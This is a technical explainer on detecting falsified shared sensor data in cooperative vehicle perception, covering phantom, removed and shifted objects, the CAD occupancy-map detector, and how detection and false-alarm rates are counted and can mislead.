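# Detecting attacks on shared vehicle perception by cross-checking sensor views: detection rates, false alarms and warning time

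## How vehicles share what they see, and how the shared picture can be falsified

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other sensor data by radio, and each combines what it receives with its own sensor data to get a fuller picture of the road than it could build alone. Papers and standards also call this "collaborative" or "collective" perception, and call the radio link V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything. But a car that acts on other cars' data also takes on their errors, including deliberate ones. A dishonest participant can add a nonexistent vehicle to another car's picture or remove a real one. To catch such attacks, researchers have developed detectors that compare several vehicles' views and raise an alarm when they contradict each other.

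The ego vehicle is the car that runs the detector and whose picture is under discussion. A collaborator is any other vehicle or roadside unit that sends data to the ego vehicle.

### Why one car's sensors fall short

Most of this research assumes vehicles use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) identify two basic limits of LiDAR. It cannot see through objects, and it captures distant ones at such low resolution that the software may miss them.

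In this example, the ego vehicle is in the inner lane, approaching a junction with traffic lights. A delivery van has stopped in the kerb lane just short of the crossing, with a taxi waiting behind it, and a pedestrian is stepping out in front of the van. The van hides the pedestrian from the ego vehicle, but an oncoming car and a LiDAR on the signal pole both have a clear view. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) studies nearly the same case, in which roadside equipment detects a pedestrian whom a vehicle cannot see and alerts the vehicle. The ego vehicle can help the oncoming car too, since it can see things behind the van that the oncoming car cannot. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes this as compensating for mutual blind spots.

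### What the vehicles send

In early fusion, the oncoming car sends its raw LiDAR points to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle uses the two cars' positions and headings to convert those points to its own coordinates, adds them to the points it collected, and runs its object detector on the combined cloud. The detector now has the oncoming car's points on the pedestrian, where the ego vehicle had none. Early fusion preserves all the geometry, but according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), it requires more bandwidth than current V2X systems have. It is also sensitive to delay and to errors in the two cars' positions, according to the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025).

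In intermediate fusion, the oncoming car runs the first part of a neural network on its own points and sends the result, a feature map. This is typically a grid of the road seen from above, in which each cell holds a set of numbers that the network has learned to compute from the points there. The ego vehicle aligns this grid with its own, merges the two and runs the rest of the network on the merged grid to produce boxes around objects. The pedestrian appears in the feature map as unusual values in a few cells, which a person could not interpret by looking at them. Most current research uses this scheme because it gives good accuracy for the bandwidth. Its weak point, as *SimBEV2X* explains, is that accuracy drops sharply when participants do not all run the same feature-extracting network. Some newer systems add adapters that translate between networks.

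In late fusion, the oncoming car detects objects itself and sends only the results. Each result is a box with a position, a size and a label, which the ego vehicle merges with its own list. The messages are small, and the two cars can have different sensors and software. However, the ego vehicle cannot see the sensor data that produced a box, and *SafeCoop* (2025) notes that errors made at the sender propagate with little opportunity for correction.

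Zhang and colleagues write all three schemes as one formula, here slightly simplified:

y = g( f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(X_N) )

V is the ego vehicle's sensor data, A is the data of one collaborator, and X₁ to X_N are the data of the others. The function f is the processing before sending, g is the processing after, and y is the list of objects the ego vehicle acts on. In early fusion almost no processing happens before sending, and in late fusion nearly all of it does. The ego vehicle always receives f(A), not A itself, and the formula does not ensure that the data received as f(A) comes from a real measurement. The calculation repeats every frame, or sensing cycle, which usually lasts 100 milliseconds for a LiDAR.

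The sharing scheme also determines what evidence a detector can use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* that this evidence can be sensor points, learned features or detected objects, depending on the stage at which vehicles share data.

### Phantom, missing and shifted objects

If one collaborator at the junction, a grey car in the side street, sends false data, it can distort the ego vehicle's picture in three ways. Each leads the ego vehicle to act differently.

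A phantom object is one that appears in the fused picture but does not exist on the road. Papers usually call creating one "spoofing". For example, the picture might show a stationary car just past a traffic light, causing the ego vehicle to brake hard for nothing and risk being hit from behind. The vehicle may still stop even if it notices that the object contradicts its own sensors. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) works through a case in which a car gives equal weight to its own sensors and to radio messages. The messages report a stationary vehicle ahead, the sensors find none, and the conflict sends the car into fail-safe mode.

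In the reverse case, which papers call "removal", a real object vanishes from the fused picture. Here the pedestrian vanishes, so the ego vehicle does not yield. It is arguably worse off than a car with no radio, whose software might treat the space in front of the van as unknown and slow down. Ansari and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a message declares a space free when an object stands in it. The receiving car can check that message against its own sensors only once it has a line of sight to the space, which may be late.

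A shifted object is real, but its position or heading in the fused picture is slightly wrong. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) study this kind of falsification in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. In the junction scene, the shifted object is the taxi behind the van. In each frame, the picture places it a little nearer to the ego vehicle's lane, by half a metre or less. No single frame looks alarming, but the software that tracks the taxi uses the sequence of frames and predicts that it is pulling out. The ego vehicle then brakes for a lane change that is not happening. The opposite error, in which the taxi pulls out but the picture still shows it in its lane, is more dangerous because the ego vehicle carries on.

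### What the attacker can and cannot do

Papers in this field make mostly the same assumptions about the attacker, known as the threat model. The attacker controls at least one participating vehicle that has valid credentials. It has full access to that vehicle's sensors, software and radio, and can send any data in the vehicle's name. It cannot break the cryptography or alter messages from other vehicles, and it does not have their data for the current frame when it prepares its own.

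Zhang and colleagues also assumed in 2023 that some nearby vehicles are honest and beyond the attacker's reach, arguing that taking over every car around a victim on a busy road would be impractical and too expensive. The assumption is reasonable there but much weaker on an empty road at night, where the ego vehicle may have a single collaborator and no third vehicle to check against. Some detectors need only one honest vehicle to observe the falsified spot, while others, as Liu and colleagues describe them, rely on the majority of vehicles being honest.

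These papers mostly leave out attacks on the sensors themselves, such as shining laser pulses into another car's LiDAR, because those threaten any automated car, connected or not. However, Ansari and colleagues mention that a vehicle whose sensors someone has blinded from outside will unintentionally fail to report objects it should have seen, which looks like deliberate omission to a detector.

### Why signatures and encryption do not settle the matter

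In the scheme that Ansari and colleagues describe, which follows the IEEE 1609.2 standard, the sender signs every V2X message and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key from the sender's certificate. A valid signature establishes that the message came from a holder of valid credentials and that nobody changed it on the way, so someone without credentials cannot send a message that passes the check.

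Signing messages does not stop an attack from the grey car, which holds a certificate. Its owner changes the data before the software signs it, so the signature is valid and shows where the data came from, but not whether it is true. Ansari and colleagues call the result "authenticated-but-wrong data". Encryption doesn't help either, because it keeps outsiders from reading or altering a message in transit, and this data is false before it is sent. Running the perception software in a protected enclave on secure hardware would make tampering harder, but Zhang and colleagues judged in 2023 that this approach was difficult to deploy and open to side-channel attacks.

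Signatures are still useful after an attack because they tie a false message to a certificate. Ansari and colleagues identified 16 attacks on the European message format and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. They scored the attacks low on stealth partly because the attacker exposes its certificate each time. That reasoning holds only if someone first notices that the content is false. Privacy rules weaken the link further. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets the format, requires in *Collective Perception Service* (2023) that a private vehicle switching to a new certificate also change its station identifier and report all its detected objects as new. A receiver that keeps a trust score, a running measure of how much it believes a collaborator, would have to start again at each switch or find a way to recognise the same car.

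### Comparing views of the same place

The falsehood cannot be detected from the message itself, so the message has to be checked against other evidence, most obviously another vehicle's view. A patch of road is either empty or occupied at a given moment, so two vehicles with a clear view of it at that moment should agree.

To cross-check the views, the ego vehicle converts them to common coordinates and compares them in the areas both vehicles could observe. The comparison needs three labels: free, occupied and unknown. A LiDAR pulse that hits a wall 40 metres away shows that the space in between is free, but the space behind the wall stays unknown. The views contradict each other only where a space is free in one and occupied in the other, so blind spots limit every detector of this kind.

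At the junction, the phantom car past the lights stands on asphalt that the oncoming car's laser pulses have just crossed, so the same spot is "occupied" in one view and "free" in another. The missing pedestrian produces the opposite conflict, because the crossing is empty in the fused picture but the oncoming car and the signal pole both get solid returns from it. The taxi is harder to check because its true and false outlines mostly overlap, and the views contradict each other only in a strip half a metre wide or less. CAD, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the best-known detector that works this way. In CAD, vehicles exchange occupancy maps with these three labels.

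A contradiction between two cars' reports shows that something is wrong, but not which car is at fault. If car A lists an object in an area that car B also covers, and B does not list it, either A has invented the object or B has suppressed it. Ansari and colleagues suggest raising the level of suspicion for both. Identifying the car at fault requires a third view or the ego vehicle's own.

Vehicles' views can disagree even when none has been falsified. Their scanners take readings at different times, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so two accurate views of it can differ by roughly that much unless the software corrects for the time difference. Position errors add to the disagreement. Every detector therefore needs some tolerance, and will miss falsifications small enough to fall within it.

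Sharing only object lists creates another problem for cross-checking, which relies on several vehicles reporting the same object. These repeated reports take up limited radio capacity, and Ansari and colleagues describe European rules for dropping them when the channel is busy. Once vehicles may leave out objects that others have already reported, an object's absence from a list is no longer evidence that the place is empty.

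Checks of this kind on shared object lists are older than the work on LiDAR points and feature maps. Ambrosin and colleagues proposed one in 2019, and MISO-V followed in 2021. According to Ansari and colleagues' summary, Allig and colleagues used a Bayes filter and consistency tests between pairs of senders to estimate how trustworthy a sender's objects were. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods built for such simple messages are hard to adapt to point clouds or features.

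### Standards and deployment in 2026

Standards bodies have specified what this report calls late fusion. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) defines messages that describe detected objects. The European message from ETSI carries detected objects, a description of the sender's sensors and "perception regions", from which a receiver can work out which areas are unoccupied. A cross-check could use this data. According to the specification, a receiver with enough independent sources of intact data may be able to identify data that someone corrupted at the source, but checking the validity of received messages is optional. ETSI later published *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), and SAE International published *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025).

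Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports more than two million vehicles built with its Car2X radio for Europe, which warns drivers of traffic jams, accidents, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, the European industry body for these systems, places the sharing of perceived objects among its later "Day 2" services, and its *Features* (2025) lists it as optional for manufacturers. The same document recommends that vehicles report discrepancies to a misbehaviour authority, but it lists only discrepancies in another vehicle's own position, speed and heading, not in the objects that vehicle reports seeing.

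USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million US federal programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Texas and Utah held their readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona's is due later in the year. The Texas and Utah demonstrations covered red-light warnings, priority for emergency vehicles and the safety of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Cars that pass sensor data directly to each other have reached public trials. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from the industry association 5GAA, reports one in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning about a crossing pedestrian.

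## How true and false alarms are counted on attacked scenes

A detector that compares views gives a score to each thing it checks. For a box, the score might be the number of square metres that lie on road another vehicle sees as free. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. To measure how well this works, researchers run it on scenes where they already know what is false, and sort the results into four groups. True positives (TP) are anomalies that set off an alarm, and false negatives (FN) are anomalies that do not. False positives (FP) are normal cases that set off an alarm, and true negatives (TN) are normal cases that do not. Three rates follow:

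- TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The true positive rate (TPR), which some papers call recall or detection rate, is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases on which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common anomalies are, so a figure from a test set full of attacks does not apply to roads where attacks are rare.

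These formulas are standard, but papers differ in what they count as one case and what they count as an anomaly, and both choices can greatly change the rates.

### One scene, counted several ways

In this invented example, the ego vehicle's fused picture contains 20 boxes. Seventeen surround real vehicles, and one is a phantom that a dishonest collaborator added. The other two are benign faults, where the perception software mistook spray behind a lorry and a reflection off wet asphalt for cars.

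The alarm threshold is 1.5 square metres. The phantom scores 6.0 and the spray 3.0. A real van scores 2.0, because its box sits partly beside the van. The reflection scores 0.5, since most of its box lies outside every other vehicle's view. The remaining 16 vehicles score less than that. The detector therefore raises three alarms, on the phantom, the spray and the van.

If benign faults count as anomalies, there are three anomalies and 17 normal boxes. The detector catches two of the three and raises one false alarm, for a TPR of 67%, an FPR of 6% and a precision of 67%. If only attacks count, there is one anomaly and 19 normal boxes, and the same alarms give a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 11% and a precision of 33%. Either rule can be reasonable. Counting faults suits a car deciding whether to brake for a box, since the decision depends on whether the box is real, whatever the cause. Counting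 only attacks suits a car deciding whether to stop trusting a collaborator, since that depends on whether the collaborator sent false data deliberately.

Suppose the attack lasts ten frames and the detector flags the phantom in six of them. When researchers replay the same frames without the attack, the detector raises a false alarm in three. The same three false alarms occur in the attacked run, two of them in frames where the detector misses the phantom. Suppose also that the ego vehicle has four collaborators, and that by the end the detector has marked the dishonest one and one honest one as untrusted.

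| One case is | An anomaly is | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box in the first frame | The phantom or a benign fault | 2/3 = 67% | 1/17 = 6% |
| A box in the first frame | The phantom only | 1/1 = 100% | 2/19 = 11% |
| The target region in each frame | The phantom's location | 6/10 = 60% | No normal cases |
| A frame | A frame from the attacked run | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% |
| A scenario | The attacked run | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |
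| A collaborator | The dishonest one | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |

The frame count is higher than the target-region count because any alarm in an attacked frame counts as a detection, and two of the eight detections were alarms about something else. Counting over longer units makes this worse, because almost any detector will raise at least one alarm in a long enough scenario.

A missing object has no box, so researchers also have to go through the real objects and treat each one without a box as an anomaly.

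### What published tests count

In their 2023 tests of CAD, Zhang and colleagues counted true and false alarms over whole LiDAR frames and treated benign faults as anomalies. They separately reported the share of attacks that set off an alarm in the target region. The two measures can differ widely. Against an attack that filled each frame with dozens of false boxes, CAD flagged every attacked frame but had a TPR of only 34%, because many of the boxes were beyond the range of the vehicles' maps. Benign faults beyond that range also lowered its TPR on missing objects.

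The labelling rule also affected the number of false alarms. A box counted as normal if it overlapped a real object at all. Most of CAD's false alarms were on boxes whose intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the combined area, was below 0.5. These boxes were badly placed, like the van's in the example, so a stricter rule would have counted many of these false alarms as true positives.

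Other tests count vehicles. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates SABER, a detector that keeps a trust score for each collaborator. The paper's TPR is the share of attackers whose score is below a threshold in the last frame of the attack, and its FPR is the share of honest vehicles in the same scenes whose score is below that threshold. The paper also measures FPR just before the attack begins, when distrusting the future attacker counts as a false alarm because it is still behaving honestly.

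By contrast, *IPEK* (2026), which describes a trust scheme for vehicular networks, counts a vehicle that the researchers designated as an attacker as a true positive even if the scheme revokes it before it has attacked anyone. This rule gives every method the same denominators, but it also counts a lucky guess as a correct detection.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller unit, the feature map that one collaborator sends in one frame. Its 42,200 labelled examples come from 9,000 frames of the simulated dataset V2X-Sim. Alongside TPR and FPR, it reports accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right. Attackers made up only 18% of the vehicles on average, so accuracy can stay high while the detector misses many of them. Against faint random noise, accuracy was 91.0% but TPR was 55.6%.

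### ROC curves, AUC and TPR at 5% FPR

All the rates so far depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, with benign faults counted as anomalies, there are 3 × 17 = 51 pairs of an anomaly and a normal box. The anomaly scores higher in every pair except the reflection (0.5) and the van (2.0), so AUC is 50/51, or 0.98. If only the phantom counts as an anomaly, AUC is 1.

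AUC does not show whether a detector works at the threshold it uses. Liu and colleagues tested SABER against phantom objects in late fusion and measured an AUC of 0.948 when the attack lasted five frames and 0.958 when it lasted ten. At their fixed threshold, TPR was 1.24% after five frames and 100% after ten. After five frames, or half a second, the attackers' scores were already lower than most honest vehicles' scores, but hardly any had fallen far enough to set off an alarm.

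Another common measure is TPR at 5% FPR. Researchers set the threshold so that 5% of normal cases set off an alarm, then measure the TPR at that threshold. This allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores have different scales, but it needs many normal cases. With 17 normal boxes, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 5.9%, so staying within 5% means allowing none. An FPR of 5% is also high for a car that checks ten frames a second.

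### Where the attacked scenes come from

Nobody has a large record of real attacks on cooperative perception, so researchers take recordings of ordinary traffic and falsify part of what one vehicle sends. They know exactly what they changed, so they have the correct labels.

Adv-OPV2V, from Zhang and colleagues in 2023, is based on OPV2V, a dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA and the traffic simulator SUMO. Adv-OPV2V has 300 scenarios for attacks that add a phantom object and 300 for attacks that remove a real one. Each lasts ten frames and contains three to five connected vehicles, of which one is the attacker and another is the victim, the ego vehicle under attack. Each scenario specifies either the phantom's path or the existing vehicle to remove. The target is always within 30 metres of the victim, where a perception error could plausibly affect driving.

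The same group made Adv-MCity at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing automated vehicles. They drove three Lincoln cars with LiDAR, precise GPS and V2X radios among other vehicles and recorded the sensor and network data. They built eight scenarios from the recordings, four with phantom objects and four with missing ones. The scenarios include real sensor noise and radio delays, but with only eight, one extra miss changes a scenario-level rate by 12.5 percentage points. The code that Zhang and colleagues released reproduces the detection results on the simulated scenes, but not the real-world cases or the comparisons with other detectors.

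V2X-Real is a larger set of real recordings. *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) reports that it has 33,000 LiDAR frames from two connected vehicles and two roadside units, with more than 1.2 million labelled boxes. The recordings contain no attacks, so researchers add them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on shifted objects used 200 single-frame and 45 multi-frame cases built from V2X-Real, and 300 and 102 from OPV2V. Labels are also less certain in real recordings, because sensor noise and hand labelling shift boxes slightly even when the detection is sound. For this reason, Liu and colleagues' study of trust poisoning accepted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.3 on V2X-Real, compared with 0.5 on OPV2V.

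Case selection matters as much as the source of the recordings. For their single-frame tests, Zhang and colleagues kept only targets that the attacker could see well and that the perception software had detected correctly before the attack. This lets them attribute any later error to the attack, but it excludes scenes where perception was already performing poorly, and a cross-check is probably least reliable in those scenes. In the SABER tests, at least two honest vehicles had to be able to see each phantom's position throughout the attack. A detector that relies on witnesses will do better under that condition than on a road with blind spots.

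Many cases can also come from the same few drives. The 102 multi-frame OPV2V cases in the 2026 study cover only 13 scenarios, so their results are not 102 independent measurements.

### Attack success, bypass rates and recovered accuracy

Papers also report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended false picture, but they define success differently. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues counted a phantom as successful if any detected box touched the target region. For shifted objects in 2026, they required an IoU above 0.5 with the shifted position. Neither criterion depends on whether the car brakes or crashes.

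Success rates and detection rates often have different denominators. In one of the SABER tests, only 32% of the eligible attempts to insert a phantom put one in the attacker's decoded output. The true positive rate (TPR) covers all attempts, so some of the attacks counted as missed had changed nothing.

An attack's success rate also needs a baseline without an attack. In the trust-poisoning study, Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get an honest vehicle distrusted. One of their targets was MATE, another detector that keeps trust scores. Even without an attack, 13% to 28% of runs met their definition of success, depending on the perception model and dataset, because MATE distrusted the honest vehicle.

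The defence-bypass rate is the share of attacks that set off no alarm, or 1 − TPR. A detector that raises an alarm on everything has a perfect bypass rate of zero, so the figure means little without the FPR.

Average precision (AP) is the standard score for an object detector. It ranks the boxes by confidence and averages precision across levels of recall. Many papers use it to show how much accuracy a defence restores after it filters out suspect data:

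recovered share = (AP with defence − AP under attack) / (AP without attack − AP under attack)

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) reports recovering 79% to 87% of the lost AP, depending on the attack. In one of its settings, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 80.7 without an attack, 17.0 under attack and 68.9 with the defence, a recovery of 81%. The ego vehicle scored 56.4 on its own, so ignoring every collaborator would have recovered 62%. The paper also reports how many vehicles its defence identified correctly, which AP does not measure. The defence found every attacker, and in one setting it wrongly identified 6% of honest vehicles as attackers.

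AP can stay high even when a detector distrusts honest vehicles most of the time. When Liu and colleagues deleted a single object from an honest vehicle's reports, MATE distrusted that vehicle in 98% of runs, yet AP was still 84%. MATE reduces a distrusted vehicle's weight in the fusion rather than removing it, and AP averages over every object in the test set. Excluding the honest vehicle from every frame lowered AP by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception model. Even this drop understates the harm if the lost object is a pedestrian in front of the car.

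### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Someone who has seen the scores in the 20-box example could raise the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5. The detector would still catch the phantom and the spray but would no longer flag the van, so the FPR would fall to zero. The new threshold may not suit the next scene, though. If a partly hidden phantom scored 2.2 there and a badly placed box around a real car scored 2.8, the detector would miss the phantom and flag the car. The tuned rates describe the best threshold for scenes the researcher has already seen, but a car on the road has to use a threshold chosen beforehand.

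For CAD's main results, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported rates at the thresholds that maximised AUC, rather than fixing thresholds in advance. This choice uses the labelled attacks, so it can favour the kinds of attack in the test set. AUC normally describes a whole ROC curve, not a single threshold. One plausible reading is that they drew a simple curve through each threshold's single point, which gives an area of (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. Maximising that area means choosing the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR.

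A threshold calibrated on clean data does not depend on which attacks are tested. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on unattacked cases, for an FPR of 5%, and then measured TPR on the attacks. SABER uses clean data to set one of its two thresholds, the one that decides which reports to examine more closely. This limits how often honest vehicles are examined, but it does not directly limit how many of them SABER ends up distrusting.

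Calibrating a detection threshold on clean data works less well when that data is noisy. On V2X-Real, CAD had to estimate its maps from noisy real sensor points, and vehicles disagreed a lot even in unattacked frames. Keeping FPR at 5% there meant tolerating more disagreement, and CAD's TPR on shifted objects fell to less than half its value in simulation with the same fusion model. A threshold carried over from the simulated data would probably have kept TPR higher but caused many more false alarms.

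## Checking detected objects against maps of free and occupied space

Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) checks the ego vehicle's fused picture against maps that show where nearby vehicles saw empty road and where they saw something solid. A detected object on empty road suggests a phantom, and something solid with no detected object suggests that an object is missing from the picture. Zhang and colleagues posted the design in 2023 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Papers on newer attacks and detectors still compare against it.

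The maps are useful because each vehicle builds its map from its own LiDAR points, using fairly simple geometry, before any fusion. A dishonest collaborator can therefore add a phantom to the ego vehicle's list of detected objects, but not to an honest vehicle's map.

### How a vehicle draws its map

The software builds the maps alongside normal perception, once per LiDAR frame. It first uses a high-definition street map to discard points that are not on the road, so a pedestrian waiting on the pavement does not appear in any map until they step off the kerb. It then looks for the ground with RANSAC, an algorithm that fits planes to small random samples of points and keeps the plane that agrees with the most points. After removing the ground points, it groups the rest by density, so that points close together form one cluster, and counts each cluster as one object on the road.

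The map has three labels, one of which is "occupied". Each occupied region is the convex hull of a cluster of points, which is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the points as seen from above. If a scanner hits only the back and one side of a car, the points form an L, and the hull is a triangle covering about half the car. If two cars stand so close together that the software puts them in one cluster, the hull also covers the gap between them.

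The simplest way to map free space is to divide the surroundings into equal sectors centred on the scanner and, in each sector, mark everything in front of the nearest non-ground point as free. Zhang and colleagues also describe a more careful method. A LiDAR has a stack of lasers, each of which traces a ring on the ground as the scanner turns. The software sorts the points by ring and into 360 one-degree sectors. Where several neighbouring rings in a sector contain only ground points, it joins them into one polygon. It marks the polygon as free only if no object point falls inside it, which guards against missing things that hang above the road. The simulated LiDARs had 64 lasers and those on the real test cars had 32, so the maps from the real cars were built from fewer rings.

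All other space is unknown, including the space behind objects and, in the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, everything more than 50 metres from the scanner, where the points are too sparse to cluster reliably. The 50-metre limit strongly affects the results.

The vehicle broadcasts its map as polygons rather than a grid of cells. Polygons follow an object's shape more closely, and the sender can smooth their outlines to save space. A map has about 300 to 1,000 corner points and is around 10 kilobytes, so sending ten maps a second uses about 100 kilobytes a second.

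### Moving the maps to the same moment

To correct for the time difference between vehicles' scans, each sender attaches a motion estimate to every occupied region.

The software tracks clusters from one frame to the next, matching them by features such as distance and point density. For each matched pair, it finds the shift and rotation T that best carries the old points onto the new ones:

X(now) = T · X(before)

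Dividing the shift and rotation by the time between the two frames gives the motion per unit of time. When the ego vehicle receives the map, it works out how much older or newer the map is than its own latest scan, multiplies the motion by that gap and moves the region by the result, leaving the free areas where they are. It then cuts the moved region out of the sender's free area so that no patch of road has two labels.

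### Comparing and merging the maps

The ego vehicle now has a set of maps for the same moment. Call the occupied area in vehicle i's map Oᵢ and the free area Fᵢ, with the ego vehicle as number 0. The conflict area C is all the ground that one vehicle marked as occupied and another marked as free:

C = all overlaps Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ, for every pair of vehicles i and j

CAD ignores conflicts smaller than a threshold, σ_occ, because the time correction is never perfect. Larger conflicts trigger an alert that at least one map is wrong.

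Next, the ego vehicle merges the maps into one occupied area O and one free area F:

O = O₀ ∪ ( (O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_N) − C − F₀ )

F = F₀ ∪ ( (F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_N) − C − O₀ )

The ego vehicle keeps everything in its own map. It adds ground from the other maps only where no maps conflict, and it marks disputed ground outside its own map as unknown. CAD trusts the ego map unless a separate detector finds tampering with the ego vehicle's own sensors.

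### Checking the detected objects

CAD then compares the merged map with the boxes that the perception software produced. It computes one area for each box y and one for each occupied region o:

phantom area = area of ( y ∩ F )

missing area = area of ( o − Y )

The phantom area is the part of a detected object's box that lies on free road, and the missing area is the part of a solid object that no box covers. CAD, by Zhang and colleagues, raises an alarm when the phantom area exceeds a threshold σ_spoof or the missing area exceeds a threshold σ_remove.

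The 2024 paper did not set these thresholds in advance. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on shifted objects, which shares two authors with the CAD paper, puts CAD's threshold at about 2.7 square metres, a value good enough for an example.

The phantom car at the junction has a box 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, covering 10 square metres just past the traffic lights. The stopped van hides most of the spot from the ego vehicle, whose map shows the nearest 1.5 metres of the box (3 square metres) as free and the rest as unknown. The oncoming car's map shows the far 4.5 metres (9 square metres) as free. The two free areas overlap by 2 square metres and together cover the whole box. The grey car, which sent the phantom, marks the spot as unknown in its own map.

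No map marks the spot as occupied, so the maps do not conflict. The merged free area covers all 10 square metres of the box, almost four times the threshold, so CAD raises an alarm. The ego vehicle's own map shows only 3 square metres of the box as free, which would have been just enough to detect the phantom.

Suppose the taxi behind the van vanishes from the fused picture. The honest maps still contain an occupied region there, and no box covers it. If the scanners hit only the taxi's back and one side, the region is a triangle of perhaps 5 square metres, again over the threshold but by less. CAD generally has a smaller area to detect when an object is missing than when one is a phantom, because a hull covers only what the scanners have hit, while a phantom's box is always complete.

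### Results by type of attack

These are the 2024 figures that Zhang and colleagues reported for CAD on their simulated Adv-OPV2V scenarios:

| Fusion | False picture | Alarm at the target | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Phantom object | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate | Phantom object | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Late | Phantom object | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |
| Early | Missing object | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
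| Intermediate | Missing object | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |

The "alarm at the target" column counts only alarms at the location the attacker chose, whereas TPR and FPR cover whole frames, including any benign faults in them.

The table has no row for missing objects in late fusion because the attack made the car vanish in only 0.3% of attempts. Leaving a car out of one list does not remove it from the others.

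CAD raised an alarm at the target in 81% to 84% of scenarios, about equally often for phantom and missing objects. But its TPR was about twice as high for phantoms, because perception software often misses real vehicles, especially distant ones. Each missed vehicle counts as an anomaly, just like one an attacker has removed, and many are outside the 50-metre range of the maps, where CAD has nothing to compare.

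A few such misses are enough to produce the gap. Suppose each frame contains one vehicle that the attacker removed and one distant vehicle that the software missed by itself. If CAD catches 84% of the removed vehicles and none of the distant ones, its TPR is 0.84 / 2, or 42%, almost exactly the figure for intermediate fusion. So a TPR of around 40% is compatible with CAD catching most of the attacks. It is still a weakness if the aim is to find every vehicle the software has missed, although a vehicle 60 metres away is usually less urgent than one at 15 metres.

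A more recent test supports this reading. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran CAD on the same dataset and measured a TPR of 72.0% for missing objects at an FPR of 1.0%, and 71.2% for phantoms at 0.8%, so the gap between the two had nearly disappeared. Their setup was not identical, but such a large difference between two tests of the same detector on the same scenes probably comes more from how each team counted than from how well CAD detects missing cars.

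### Where the headline figure of 91.5% comes from

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%, but no row in the table contains 91.5%. They left both the abstract's figures and the table unchanged in the conference proceedings. The appendix to the released code includes the 3% but not the 91.5%.

The most likely explanation is a different denominator. The rates of alarms at the target are shares of all attack scenarios, including those in which the attack failed and there was nothing to find. For the four attacks on early and intermediate fusion, the success rates (86.0%, 87.3%, 90.0% and 99.3%) add up to 362.6 and the matching alarm rates add up to 332.0. Dividing the second total by the first, so that only successful attacks count, gives 91.6%, which is within rounding error of the headline rate. The false positive rate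 in those four rows averages 2.95%, which rounds to 3%.

This reconstruction fits both numbers, but it assumes that every alarm at a target came from a successful attack. If it is right, the 91.5% is a share of successful attacks and the 3% is a rate over everything in the frame, so the two headline figures do not form a point on an ROC curve. At an FPR of about 3%, the TPR is roughly 80% for phantoms and 40% for missing objects.

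The rates behind the pooled figure also vary. The same division gives 97% for phantoms in early fusion but 84% for missing objects in intermediate fusion. The rate for phantoms in late fusion, which the headline figure seems to leave out, is 82%.

### What moves the rates

Timing has the largest effect. Zhang and colleagues delayed each LiDAR frame by 100 milliseconds with a probability of one half. CAD's time correction raised TPR at an FPR below 5% from 35% to 60% for phantoms and from 15% to 40% for missing objects.

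The size of the effect makes sense given the thresholds. If the ego vehicle compares an up-to-date box around a car at 50 km/h with an uncorrected map from one frame earlier, the front 1.4 metres of the box lie on road that the map shows as free. For a car 2 metres wide, that is 2.8 square metres, just over the threshold of 2.7. Without the correction, the check would repeatedly mistake parts of ordinary moving cars for phantom objects, and false alarms could only be limited by raising the threshold and missing more attacks.

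Zhang and colleagues describe the corrected rates as close to those on perfectly timed data. This is true for missing objects, but the 60% for phantoms is about 20 points below the figures in the main table, so the correction seems to recover much of the loss but not all of it.

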